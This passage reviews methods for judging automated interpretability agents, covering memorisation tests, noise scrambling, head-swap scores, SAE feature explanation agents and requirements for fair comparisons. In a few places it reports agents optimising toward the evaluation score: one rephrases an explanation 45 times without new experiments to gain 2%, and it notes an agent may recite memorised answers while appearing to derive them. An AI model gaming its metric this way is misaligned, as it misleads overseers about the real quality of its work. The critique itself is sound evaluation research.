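Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the score of the correct name. They called these heads negative name movers and speculated that they help the model hedge against confident mistakes. A year later, in *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that its role is more general than the label suggests. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends back to that word and lowers its score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head suppresses "love", which makes "war" more likely.

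Copy suppression also explains the original finding. In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so head 10.7 suppresses it. The label "negative name mover" is accurate for these sentences but too specific to describe the head as a whole. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

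Haklay and colleagues' answer key for GPT-2 small uses the older label, "negative name mover", for head 10.7. Their key for Pythia-160M lists negative name movers and copy-suppression heads as separate groups. An agent that described head 10.7 as a copy-suppression head, as McDougall and colleagues do, would be closer to the truth than the GPT-2 key but might lose credit for it.

An agent that disagrees with a published analysis isn't necessarily wrong, because a behaviour may have more than one correct explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, and that several interpretations can fit the same circuit.

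Errors in the answer key also favour recitation over correct explanation. If 20 of 100 published labels are wrong, an agent that explains every component correctly would score 80, while one that recites the literature would score 100.

### Remembering the answer

Haklay and colleagues tested whether Claude could recite the published findings from memory. They named the circuit behind the "Mary" task, gave Claude one example sentence, and asked it to list the circuit's heads and their roles without tools or web access. In the answer they printed, Claude put 16 of the 18 heads in the right group, including all the name-mover, S-inhibition and induction heads. It left out the two negative name movers and wrongly added two heads to one group.

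GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized much of the circuit, though less accurately. It mistakenly attributed the work to Anthropic (Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and Berkeley) and described head 10.7 as suppressing the wrong name. A judge that has memorized the published answer could credit a vague explanation with details it doesn't contain or, in this case, compare it with an inaccurate version of the circuit.

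The agent's transcripts gave little sign that Claude already knew the published answer. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations avoided the published terms, although one of the one-shot explanations called head 9.9 a "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published answer perfectly. A reader of the transcripts alone could easily have concluded that Claude had worked everything out from the experiments.

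A model can also guess the published explanation without having memorised it. When asked about the circuit for objects in boxes, Claude said every time that it didn't know it, but then outlined how such a circuit would have to work. Some heads would link each object to its box, others would find the box in the question, and later ones would retrieve the object. This is close to the published account. Since the agent is given the components and has to supply only their roles, a good guess about the algorithm provides much of what the task requires.

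### Scrambling the evidence

To see how much the agent depends on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results on the "Mary" task. They randomly rearranged the numbers that a tool returned, then mixed the rearranged version with the original:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot \text{original} + \alpha \cdot \text{rearranged}$$

The noise level $\alpha$ runs from 0, where the results are intact, to 1, where they are fully scrambled. If the agent works only from memory, scrambling the results should hardly affect its accuracy. Haklay and colleagues ran the agent and the one-shot system three times each at seven noise levels. Both systems' accuracy changed little up to $\alpha = 0.7$ and then fell sharply.

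The fall shows that the systems were using the results, because systems answering from memory alone would have given the same answers at $\alpha = 1$ as at $\alpha = 0$.

The flat part of the curve is harder to explain. Claude may have recognised a familiar circuit from a few clues and filled in the rest from memory, or the results may still have been readable. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9. At $\alpha = 0.7$, "Mary" keeps 0.27, and an arbitrary word receives 0.63. The arbitrary word now ranks first, but if the scrambling differs between prompts, that word will change while the recipient's name stays second. A careful reader could notice this pattern without knowing anything about the circuit.

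The sharp fall doesn't rule out memory either. The agent's instructions require it to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so a model that knows the answer might still draw a nonsensical conclusion from nonsensical results. Memory could still help it interpret intact results.

The experiment could be repeated on a circuit that Claude has never read about. If accuracy then fell at a lower level of noise, Claude was probably using memory to make up for noisy results in the original experiment. Giving the agent one head's results under another head's name would be a more direct test. An agent that relies on memory would describe the head named in the label instead of the one that produced the results.

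### Comparing heads by swapping them

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads have the same function, the model should still work about as well after they trade places. An agent's grouping of the heads is good if heads in the same group are interchangeable and heads in different groups are not. For each pair of heads, the procedure is:

1. Exchange the weights that determine where each head attends (its KQ circuit). Run the model on 40 examples and measure how much its next-word probabilities change.
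2. Undo the exchange, then swap the weights that determine what each head writes (its OV circuit). Measure the change again.
3. Average the two changes to get a distance between the heads.

The measure of change is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ:

$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

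The silhouette score then rates a grouping. For head $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and $b_i$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

and the grouping's score is the average over all heads. A head at an average distance of 0.1 from its own group and 0.3 from the nearest other group scores 0.67. A head that is closer to another group than to its own gets a negative score. Random groupings tend to come out below zero, because $b_i$ always uses whichever other group happens to be nearest.

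| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average run | Agent, best run | One-shot, average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" task, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| "Mary" task, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

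(The circuit for years is missing, probably because all its attention heads share one role, so there is no second group to compare them with.)

The agent's groups are clearly better than random ones, but on average less coherent than the published groups. The difference is tiny for colours, where even the published groups score barely above zero. The agent beats the one-shot system on two circuits and loses on three, so this measure is no stronger evidence than the answer key that the agent's experiments helped.

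Scores also vary a lot between runs. The agent's best grouping for the acronym circuit scored almost twice as high as the published one, but that circuit has only eight heads, and the average score across runs was slightly below zero. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the measure to choose the most coherent of several runs, which would be useful for a circuit that nobody has explained.

They checked the measure by comparing its scores with how closely each run agreed with the published groups. On four of the five circuits, runs with higher silhouette scores also tended to agree more with the experts. The rank correlations were between 0.32 and 0.74, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation for Pythia-160M was only 0.03. The swap measure may have failed on that circuit, or the low correlation may reflect the arbitrary cutoffs in the circuit's answer key. The check can't show which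 explanation is right, because it relies on the same published answers that the measure is supposed to replace.

There are other limits:

- The measure rates groups and ignores descriptions. An agent that correctly grouped the name movers but called them verb detectors would lose nothing.
- It doesn't detect memorisation, since an agent that recited the published groups would get the published score.
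- Haklay and colleagues use it only for attention heads, so it leaves out MLP layers.
- Two heads that hardly affect the output would seem interchangeable even if they did different things. Two heads with the same function might seem different because they sit in different layers and expect their input in different forms.

Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly argues for comparing what networks compute instead of explanations of them. A network's computations are numbers, so it is easier to define a distance between two computations than between two interpretations.

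### A circuit too recent to remember

AgenticInterpBench avoids most of the memorisation problem by using little-known artificial circuits. Khan and colleagues also tested their agent, HYVE, on a circuit in an ordinary model, Llama-3-8B. This circuit adds three numbers and was the source of the earlier example of a backup head. The paper describing it appeared after the reported training cutoffs of the language models that ran HYVE.

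The paper that described the circuit didn't give a role for each component, so Khan and colleagues worked out the roles themselves. They switched components off or replaced their outputs on 99 sums that the model normally gets right:

| Components | Role | Accuracy with one switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Head 16.21 | Carries the first number to the end of the text | 19% |
| Head 15.13 | Carries the second number | 37% |
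| Head 15.3 | Carries the third number | 75% |
| Heads 15.31 and 16.1 | Back up head 15.3 | 98% or more |
| MLP in layer 20 | Builds an intermediate result with no simple reading | 74% |
| Two later MLPs and two later heads | Promote the answer but aren't needed for it | 99% or more |

Khan and colleagues deliberately kept the four components in the last row. Under the logit lens, these components seem to help produce the answer, but switching off any one of them makes almost no difference. Including them also guards against informed guessing, because the obvious guess about them is wrong.

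Three people rated HYVE's description of each component, and the majority decided:

| Language model running HYVE | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

With only ten components, the difference between Claude and GPT-5.4 could easily be chance. Gemini's result is too far below Claude's to be explained so easily by chance. Gemini often took a component's attention pattern or logit-lens output as proof that the component caused the answer. It had written the best descriptions on AgenticInterpBench by a narrow margin, but success on the benchmark's small artificial circuits evidently didn't carry over to a model with redundant and misleading components.

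Agreement with these reference roles is better evidence that an agent can explain part of an ordinary model than a match with a famous circuit would be. The roles are still a human analysis, written by the people who built the agent, HYVE, but each one comes with measurements that others can check. The main risk is that HYVE and its makers used similar interventions. If a component seems unnecessary in those tests but matters in some other way, as the backup heads do, HYVE and the human analysis could agree and both be wrong.

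## Results on real models where the true answer is unknown

Ordinary models have no planted dependence to check an explanation against, and people have published analyses of only a few of their components. Researchers therefore compare an agent's explanation with a one-shot explanation of the same unit to see which better predicts the unit's responses. The agent may score higher because its experiments led it to a better explanation, but also because it had more attempts or revised its explanation against the same kind of test that produces the final score.

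### SAGE and other gains over a single pass

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's labels on 120 SAE features, ten from each of four layers in three language models. GPT-5 wrote the explanations for both methods, starting from the same activating passages. The table shows generative accuracy (do sentences written from an explanation activate the feature?) and predictive accuracy (does it predict activations on unseen passages?), averaged over the four layers:

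| Subject model | Generative: Neuronpedia | Generative: SAGE | Predictive: Neuronpedia | Predictive: SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4b | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

SAGE had the higher generative accuracy in all 12 layers. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen about once in 4,000 times, so the advantage is very unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the gain in any one layer is much less certain. The largest gain, from 0.12 to 0.67, is based on only ten features.

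The gain in predictive accuracy is much smaller, 0.07 on average. SAGE writes test sentences and measures how strongly they activate the feature, so it learns which words activate it and can name them. If an explanation names the string "IllegalArgument", a language model can put that string in every sentence it writes. Neuronpedia's label for the same feature is about Java exceptions, so the model has to guess which words to use. SAGE has learned something true about the feature, but an explanation can name one reliable trigger and still leave out many other inputs that activate it. Such omissions lower only predictive accuracy.

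SAGE also used far more computation than a single pass. Han and colleagues didn't test how well GPT-5 would do if it used the same amount of computation to write many labels and kept the best one.

*NeuronScope* makes a cleaner comparison by explaining neurons using the same system with and without its refinement stage. Refinement raised the average correlation between predicted and actual activations from 0.40 to 0.46 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.53 to 0.61 in Gemma-2-2B and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Qwen3-4B. It helped in every layer tested. However, the refinement agent receives each explanation's score and revises the explanation to raise that score, and the reported results use the same kind of score.

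Some of this gain could be luck. Suppose an agent writes six equally good versions of an explanation, and chance makes their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the best of the six will score about 0.06 higher than the first. The best score so far will also rise quickly and then level off, much like the curves in *NeuronScope*, which flatten after about five rounds. The refined explanation would have to beat the best of six independently written explanations to show that the feedback matters.

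In *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026), Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde studied SAE features that are hard to interpret. Their agents form hypotheses, test them on new text and revise them, and the resulting explanations predicted activations 7.7% more accurately than those from existing methods. One feature that had puzzled the researchers turned out to respond to tokens representing conceptual parallelism. They argue that many supposedly uninterpretable features are just hard to explain in a single pass.

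This is plausible, since some features show their pattern only in the right context. For example, DAFI got no response from one feature until it put "Despite" in front of each token. But choosing difficult features can exaggerate the benefit of revision. If researchers pick features whose one-shot explanations scored badly, some of those scores were low by chance, and a second attempt of any kind would do better on average. Giving the one-shot method another attempt on the same features would show the size of this effect.

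### How often a refined explanation ranks first

When Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked one-shot explanations against InterpAgent's four refined versions, a refined one came first about as often as the 80% expected from a random ranking with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and less often with GPT-4o mini. The full results show how often each version came first:

| Version | Claude, layer 17 (60 features) | Gemini, layer 17 (200 features) | Gemini, layer 13 (100 features) | GPT-4o mini, layer 17 (100 features) | GPT-4o mini, layer 13 (1,500 features) |
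|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 16.7% | 20.5% | 21.0% | 34.0% | 39.1% |
| Round 1 | 16.7% | 24.5% | 27.0% | 6.0% | 9.1% |
| Round 2 | 21.7% | 17.5% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 17.6% |
| Round 3 | 21.7% | 17.5% | 21.0% | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| Round 4 | 23.3% | 20.0% | 13.0% | 23.0% | 18.1% |

With Claude and Gemini together, the one-shot explanation ranked first for 72 of 360 features, the 20% expected from a random ranking. With GPT-4o mini, it ranked first nearly twice as often, and the first refinement did so least often.

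The 80% benchmark isn't quite right because it treats the five candidates as unrelated. Refined versions of the same explanation often resemble each other, as they did for the French feature, so they tend to be good or bad together. If all four refined versions were identical, they would count as one candidate, and an equally good one-shot explanation would come first half the time. An equally good one-shot explanation should therefore win between 20% and 50% of the time, depending on how alike the refined versions are. If the correct benchmark is near 50%, refinement helped with all three language models, but if it is near 20%, refinement made no difference with Claude and Gemini and did harm with GPT-4o mini. These win rates aren't enough to determine which is true.

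Refinement clearly helped in some cases. For the French feature, prompts written from the one-shot label activated the feature no more than the controls did (a Cohen's d of 0.00), while prompts written from the best refined label reached 2.53. It remains unclear how often this happens and whether it justifies the extra computation. InterpAgent makes 13 calls to a language model per feature instead of one and uses 16,867 tokens instead of 727, which is enough for 23 one-shot explanations.

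Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also had InterpAgent explain 14 neurons in the small model trained on Python code. Its explanations predicted the neurons' responses to new prompts with 75% accuracy on average. Accuracy was 100% for a neuron that marks try/except blocks, but no better than guessing for two of the 14. The researchers didn't score one-shot explanations of these neurons.

### DAFI, SAGE and a general coding agent

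Liu and colleagues compared DAFI with SAGE on the same 100 features of Gemma-2-2B. They also tried Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 25 features, once with a limited budget and once without a limit. The input score combines activation coverage (how often predicted positives activate the feature) with boundary rejection (how often near misses don't):

| Method | Coverage | Rejection | Input score | Tokens per feature |
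|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 84.6 | 72.8 | 78.3 | 0.80 million |
| DAFI, before revision | 83.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 | not reported |
| DAFI, after revision | 91.6 | 91.2 | 91.4 | 0.76 million |
| Claude Code, limited | 84.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 3.08 million |
| Claude Code, unlimited | 97.6 | 90.7 | 94.0 | 13.30 million |

DAFI finished 13.1 points ahead of SAGE, but it was 3.8 points ahead before it revised anything, and that initial lead came entirely from boundary rejection. One likely reason is that DAFI's instructions ask for a description with explicit exclusions. Liu and colleagues took boundary rejection from *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025), which argues that automatic explanations tend to be too broad. SAGE's tests are mostly positive, so a score that gives near misses equal weight puts it at a disadvantage.

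The other 9.3 points came during revision. Across 250 features, the weaker of the two input measures stayed the same for 64.4%, rose for 35.2% and fell for one feature. But DAFI returns whichever round had the best scores, and Liu and colleagues report those scores, so the results don't show that revising an explanation rarely makes it worse.

Part of the improvement could also come from luck on retesting. If an explanation's true coverage and rejection are both 0.8, it has a 54% chance of passing one test with five prompts of each kind, but a 90% chance of passing at least one of three such tests.

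Some revisions were real improvements. One feature's first explanation mixed the idea of "added" with related words such as "supplementary" and failed all three of DAFI's tests. After five rounds, the explanation covered expressions for adding, including "append" and "bolt on", in several languages and excluded "extra", and it passed all three tests.

Without a budget limit, Claude Code used about 17 times as many tokens as DAFI and scored 2.6 points higher, a difference that could be chance with only 25 features. It scored lower than DAFI, 54.8 against 66.7, on describing what features do to the output. Liu and colleagues gave it DAFI's basic pipeline, the pass marks and the scoring program, so it was also revising against the reported score. With the limited budget, all three descriptions passed for only 2 of the 25 features (8%), the same share as for DAFI before revision, probably because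 Claude Code rarely had enough budget left for a second round. A general agent can apparently get similar results from the same tools, but it uses many more tokens.

Most of the comparisons in this section concern only what activates a unit. Liu and colleagues also compared the input and output meanings of 215 features whose descriptions passed at both ends:

| Relation between input and output | Share | Example |
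|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 29.3% | Responds to construction materials, promotes "mortar" and "limestone" |
| Different but connected | 63.7% | Responds to currencies, promotes "Iraqi" and "Mexican" |
| No clear connection | 7.0% | Responds to "progress", promotes British forms such as "whilst" |

The last two groups together make up the 70.7% of features whose meaning differs between input and output. The exact share is uncertain because the line between the first two groups is vague. A language model sorted the features and the researchers reviewed the results, but two researchers who independently labelled 40 features agreed on only 70% of them.

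### An agent that only matched one-shot explanations

Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent to fix the faults they had found in Delphi's one-shot explanations. It could look at weak activations, write near misses, steer the model and score its own draft explanations. They compared it with Delphi and with human interpretability researchers on 27 features of Gemma-2-2B. The researchers could test their own prompts and steer the model on Neuronpedia.

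Claude Haiku 4.5 applied the explanations in two tests. In detection, it predicts which passages activate the feature, and in fuzzing, it judges whether highlighted tokens are the ones responsible. A third score, embedding, is also part of the average:

| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
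| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

(The summary of their post gives 58% for the humans and 82% and 84% for the automated methods. The 58% is for detection alone, and the comparable average is 67.6%.)

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the SAE itself limits how high the scores can go. Some features mix several meanings, or capture only part of a concept because other features capture the rest. No short explanation would predict the activations of such a feature well. To support this, they grouped the features by how much of their total activation comes from a single token. The best score for each feature averaged 91.6% in the most concentrated group and 76.7% in the least concentrated. They call this weak evidence, and each of these two groups has only five features.

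Such a ceiling may exist, but it can't explain the human experts' low scores. On the most concentrated features, the humans averaged 70.0% while the agent averaged 91.6%, so high scores were clearly possible. High scores were also possible on the "so far" feature, where Delphi's incomplete label scored far higher than the human's fuller one.

The scoring method is a more likely cause, since the scoring model seems to handle careful qualifications badly. One human explanation, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% in detection, well below the 50% expected from guessing, although it had been accurate in manual tests. Haiku may have consistently misinterpreted it. Parkhamchuk and Payne could check this by giving the same explanations to a stronger language model, or to people who hadn't seen the features before. If the human explanations then scored higher than the others,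 the scoring model was the problem, but if they still scored badly, they were probably worse than they seemed.

The agent also had its own faults. On one feature, it tested four theories and then rephrased its explanation 45 times to gain 2%, without running another experiment. In several runs, it found a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. It rarely used steering, which doesn't raise the score, although about 15% of the features Parkhamchuk and Payne studied are mainly about the output. As they adjusted the agent's instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's, because that style scored higher.

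A simple script that tried several ways of writing an explanation and kept the highest-scoring one outperformed both Delphi and the agent. Keeping the best of several attempts can therefore beat an agent that runs experiments, which is a reason to doubt the gains reported for agents that had more attempts than their rivals. The tie between Delphi and the agent resembles the result for published circuits, where one-shot explanations also matched the agent's.

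### SAIA's findings on CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues ran SAIA on two widely used image models, CLIP and YOLOv8. CLIP was trained to match pictures with text, so they scored each picture by its cosine similarity to a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist". For YOLOv8, they used the detection score. SAIA reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It also reported that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and favours rear and 45-degree views of bikers.

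They then looked for real photographs with and without each property. The average scores were:

| Concept | Generated, with property | Generated, without | Photographs, with property | Photographs, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (CLIP) | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Scientist (CLIP) | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Wine glass (CLIP) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Biker (YOLOv8) | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
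| Pedestrian (YOLOv8) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

Photographs with the property scored higher in all five cases, which Li and colleagues consider strong support for SAIA's conclusions, but the strength of the support varies a lot between cases. CLIP's averages all lie between 0.16 and 0.27, so the difference of 0.04 for scientists may be meaningful. For wine glasses, the difference fell from 0.06 on generated pictures to 0.01 on photographs. We can't treat 0.01 as evidence of reliance without knowing how much the scores vary between photographs.

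For all three CLIP concepts, the difference was smaller on photographs than on generated pictures. We should expect this if SAIA's conclusions partly fit the image generator, since SAIA revises a conclusion until it separates generated pictures.

For YOLOv8, the differences were larger on photographs than on generated pictures. The average score for pedestrians without a crosswalk was only 0.07, so the detector must have missed most of them. But generated pictures without crosswalks scored 0.33, so the missing crosswalk probably isn't the only reason. People on a crosswalk are usually in full view, while people elsewhere on a street may be far away or half hidden behind parked cars. Choosing photographs by whether they show a crosswalk doesn't control for this. A better test would replace each crosswalk in the photographs with plain asphalt and measure how far the score falls. The comparison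 for bikers has the same problem, because the difference rose from 0.03 on generated pictures to 0.15 on photographs.

The crosswalk finding would matter for safety if it held up, since people also cross roads elsewhere. But it doesn't show that revision helps, because Li and colleagues don't report photograph scores for explanations from the methods without self-reflection. A one-shot method might well have named laboratories after seeing CLIP's highest-scoring pictures of scientists.

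### What a fair comparison needs

To show that revision helps, a study should give both methods the same amount of computation and the same number of candidate explanations. It should then use a final score that the agent never saw while revising. The comparisons on language models meet few of these conditions:

| Comparison | Similar computation | Equal number of candidates | Score the agent never saw |
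|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE and Neuronpedia | No | No | Partly (predictive accuracy) |
| *NeuronScope* with and without refinement | No | No | No |
| InterpAgent and one-shot | No | No | No |
| DAFI and SAGE | Yes | No | No |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent and Delphi | No | No | No |

The best model for a fair comparison is the one that Li and colleagues ran on their planted detectors, where they gave ten separate agents one attempt each and kept the best explanation. The same idea would work for SAE features:

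1. Set a token budget for each feature. The agent spends it on experiments, while the one-shot method writes as many explanations as it can, each from a different sample of activating passages.
2. Limit both methods to the same number of finished candidates, and let each choose one using a first set of test inputs.
3. Score the two chosen explanations on a second set that neither method has seen. It should include passages with weak as well as strong activations, and inputs for which the two explanations make different predictions.

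Explanations can also be tested by using them for a practical task. Liu and colleagues took 500 pairs of a concept and a feature, and tried to steer Gemma-2-2B towards each concept by amplifying the paired feature. A language model read DAFI's explanations and scores and judged which features would work well. Keeping only those features improved steering by 23.2% over using all of them, and by 30.5% over an existing filter. DAFI hadn't revised its explanations against the steering results, so this is independent evidence that they are useful. Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the selection with DAFI's first explanations, so we don't know whether revision made them more useful.

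A fair comparison also needs enough features. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation, across features, of the difference between the two methods' scores, and let $\delta$ be the true average difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level, a study needs about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

features. If $\sigma$ is 20 percentage points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 125 features. With 27 features, Parkhamchuk and Payne could reliably have detected only a difference of about 11 points. Their agent could therefore be several points better or worse than Delphi without the study showing it.
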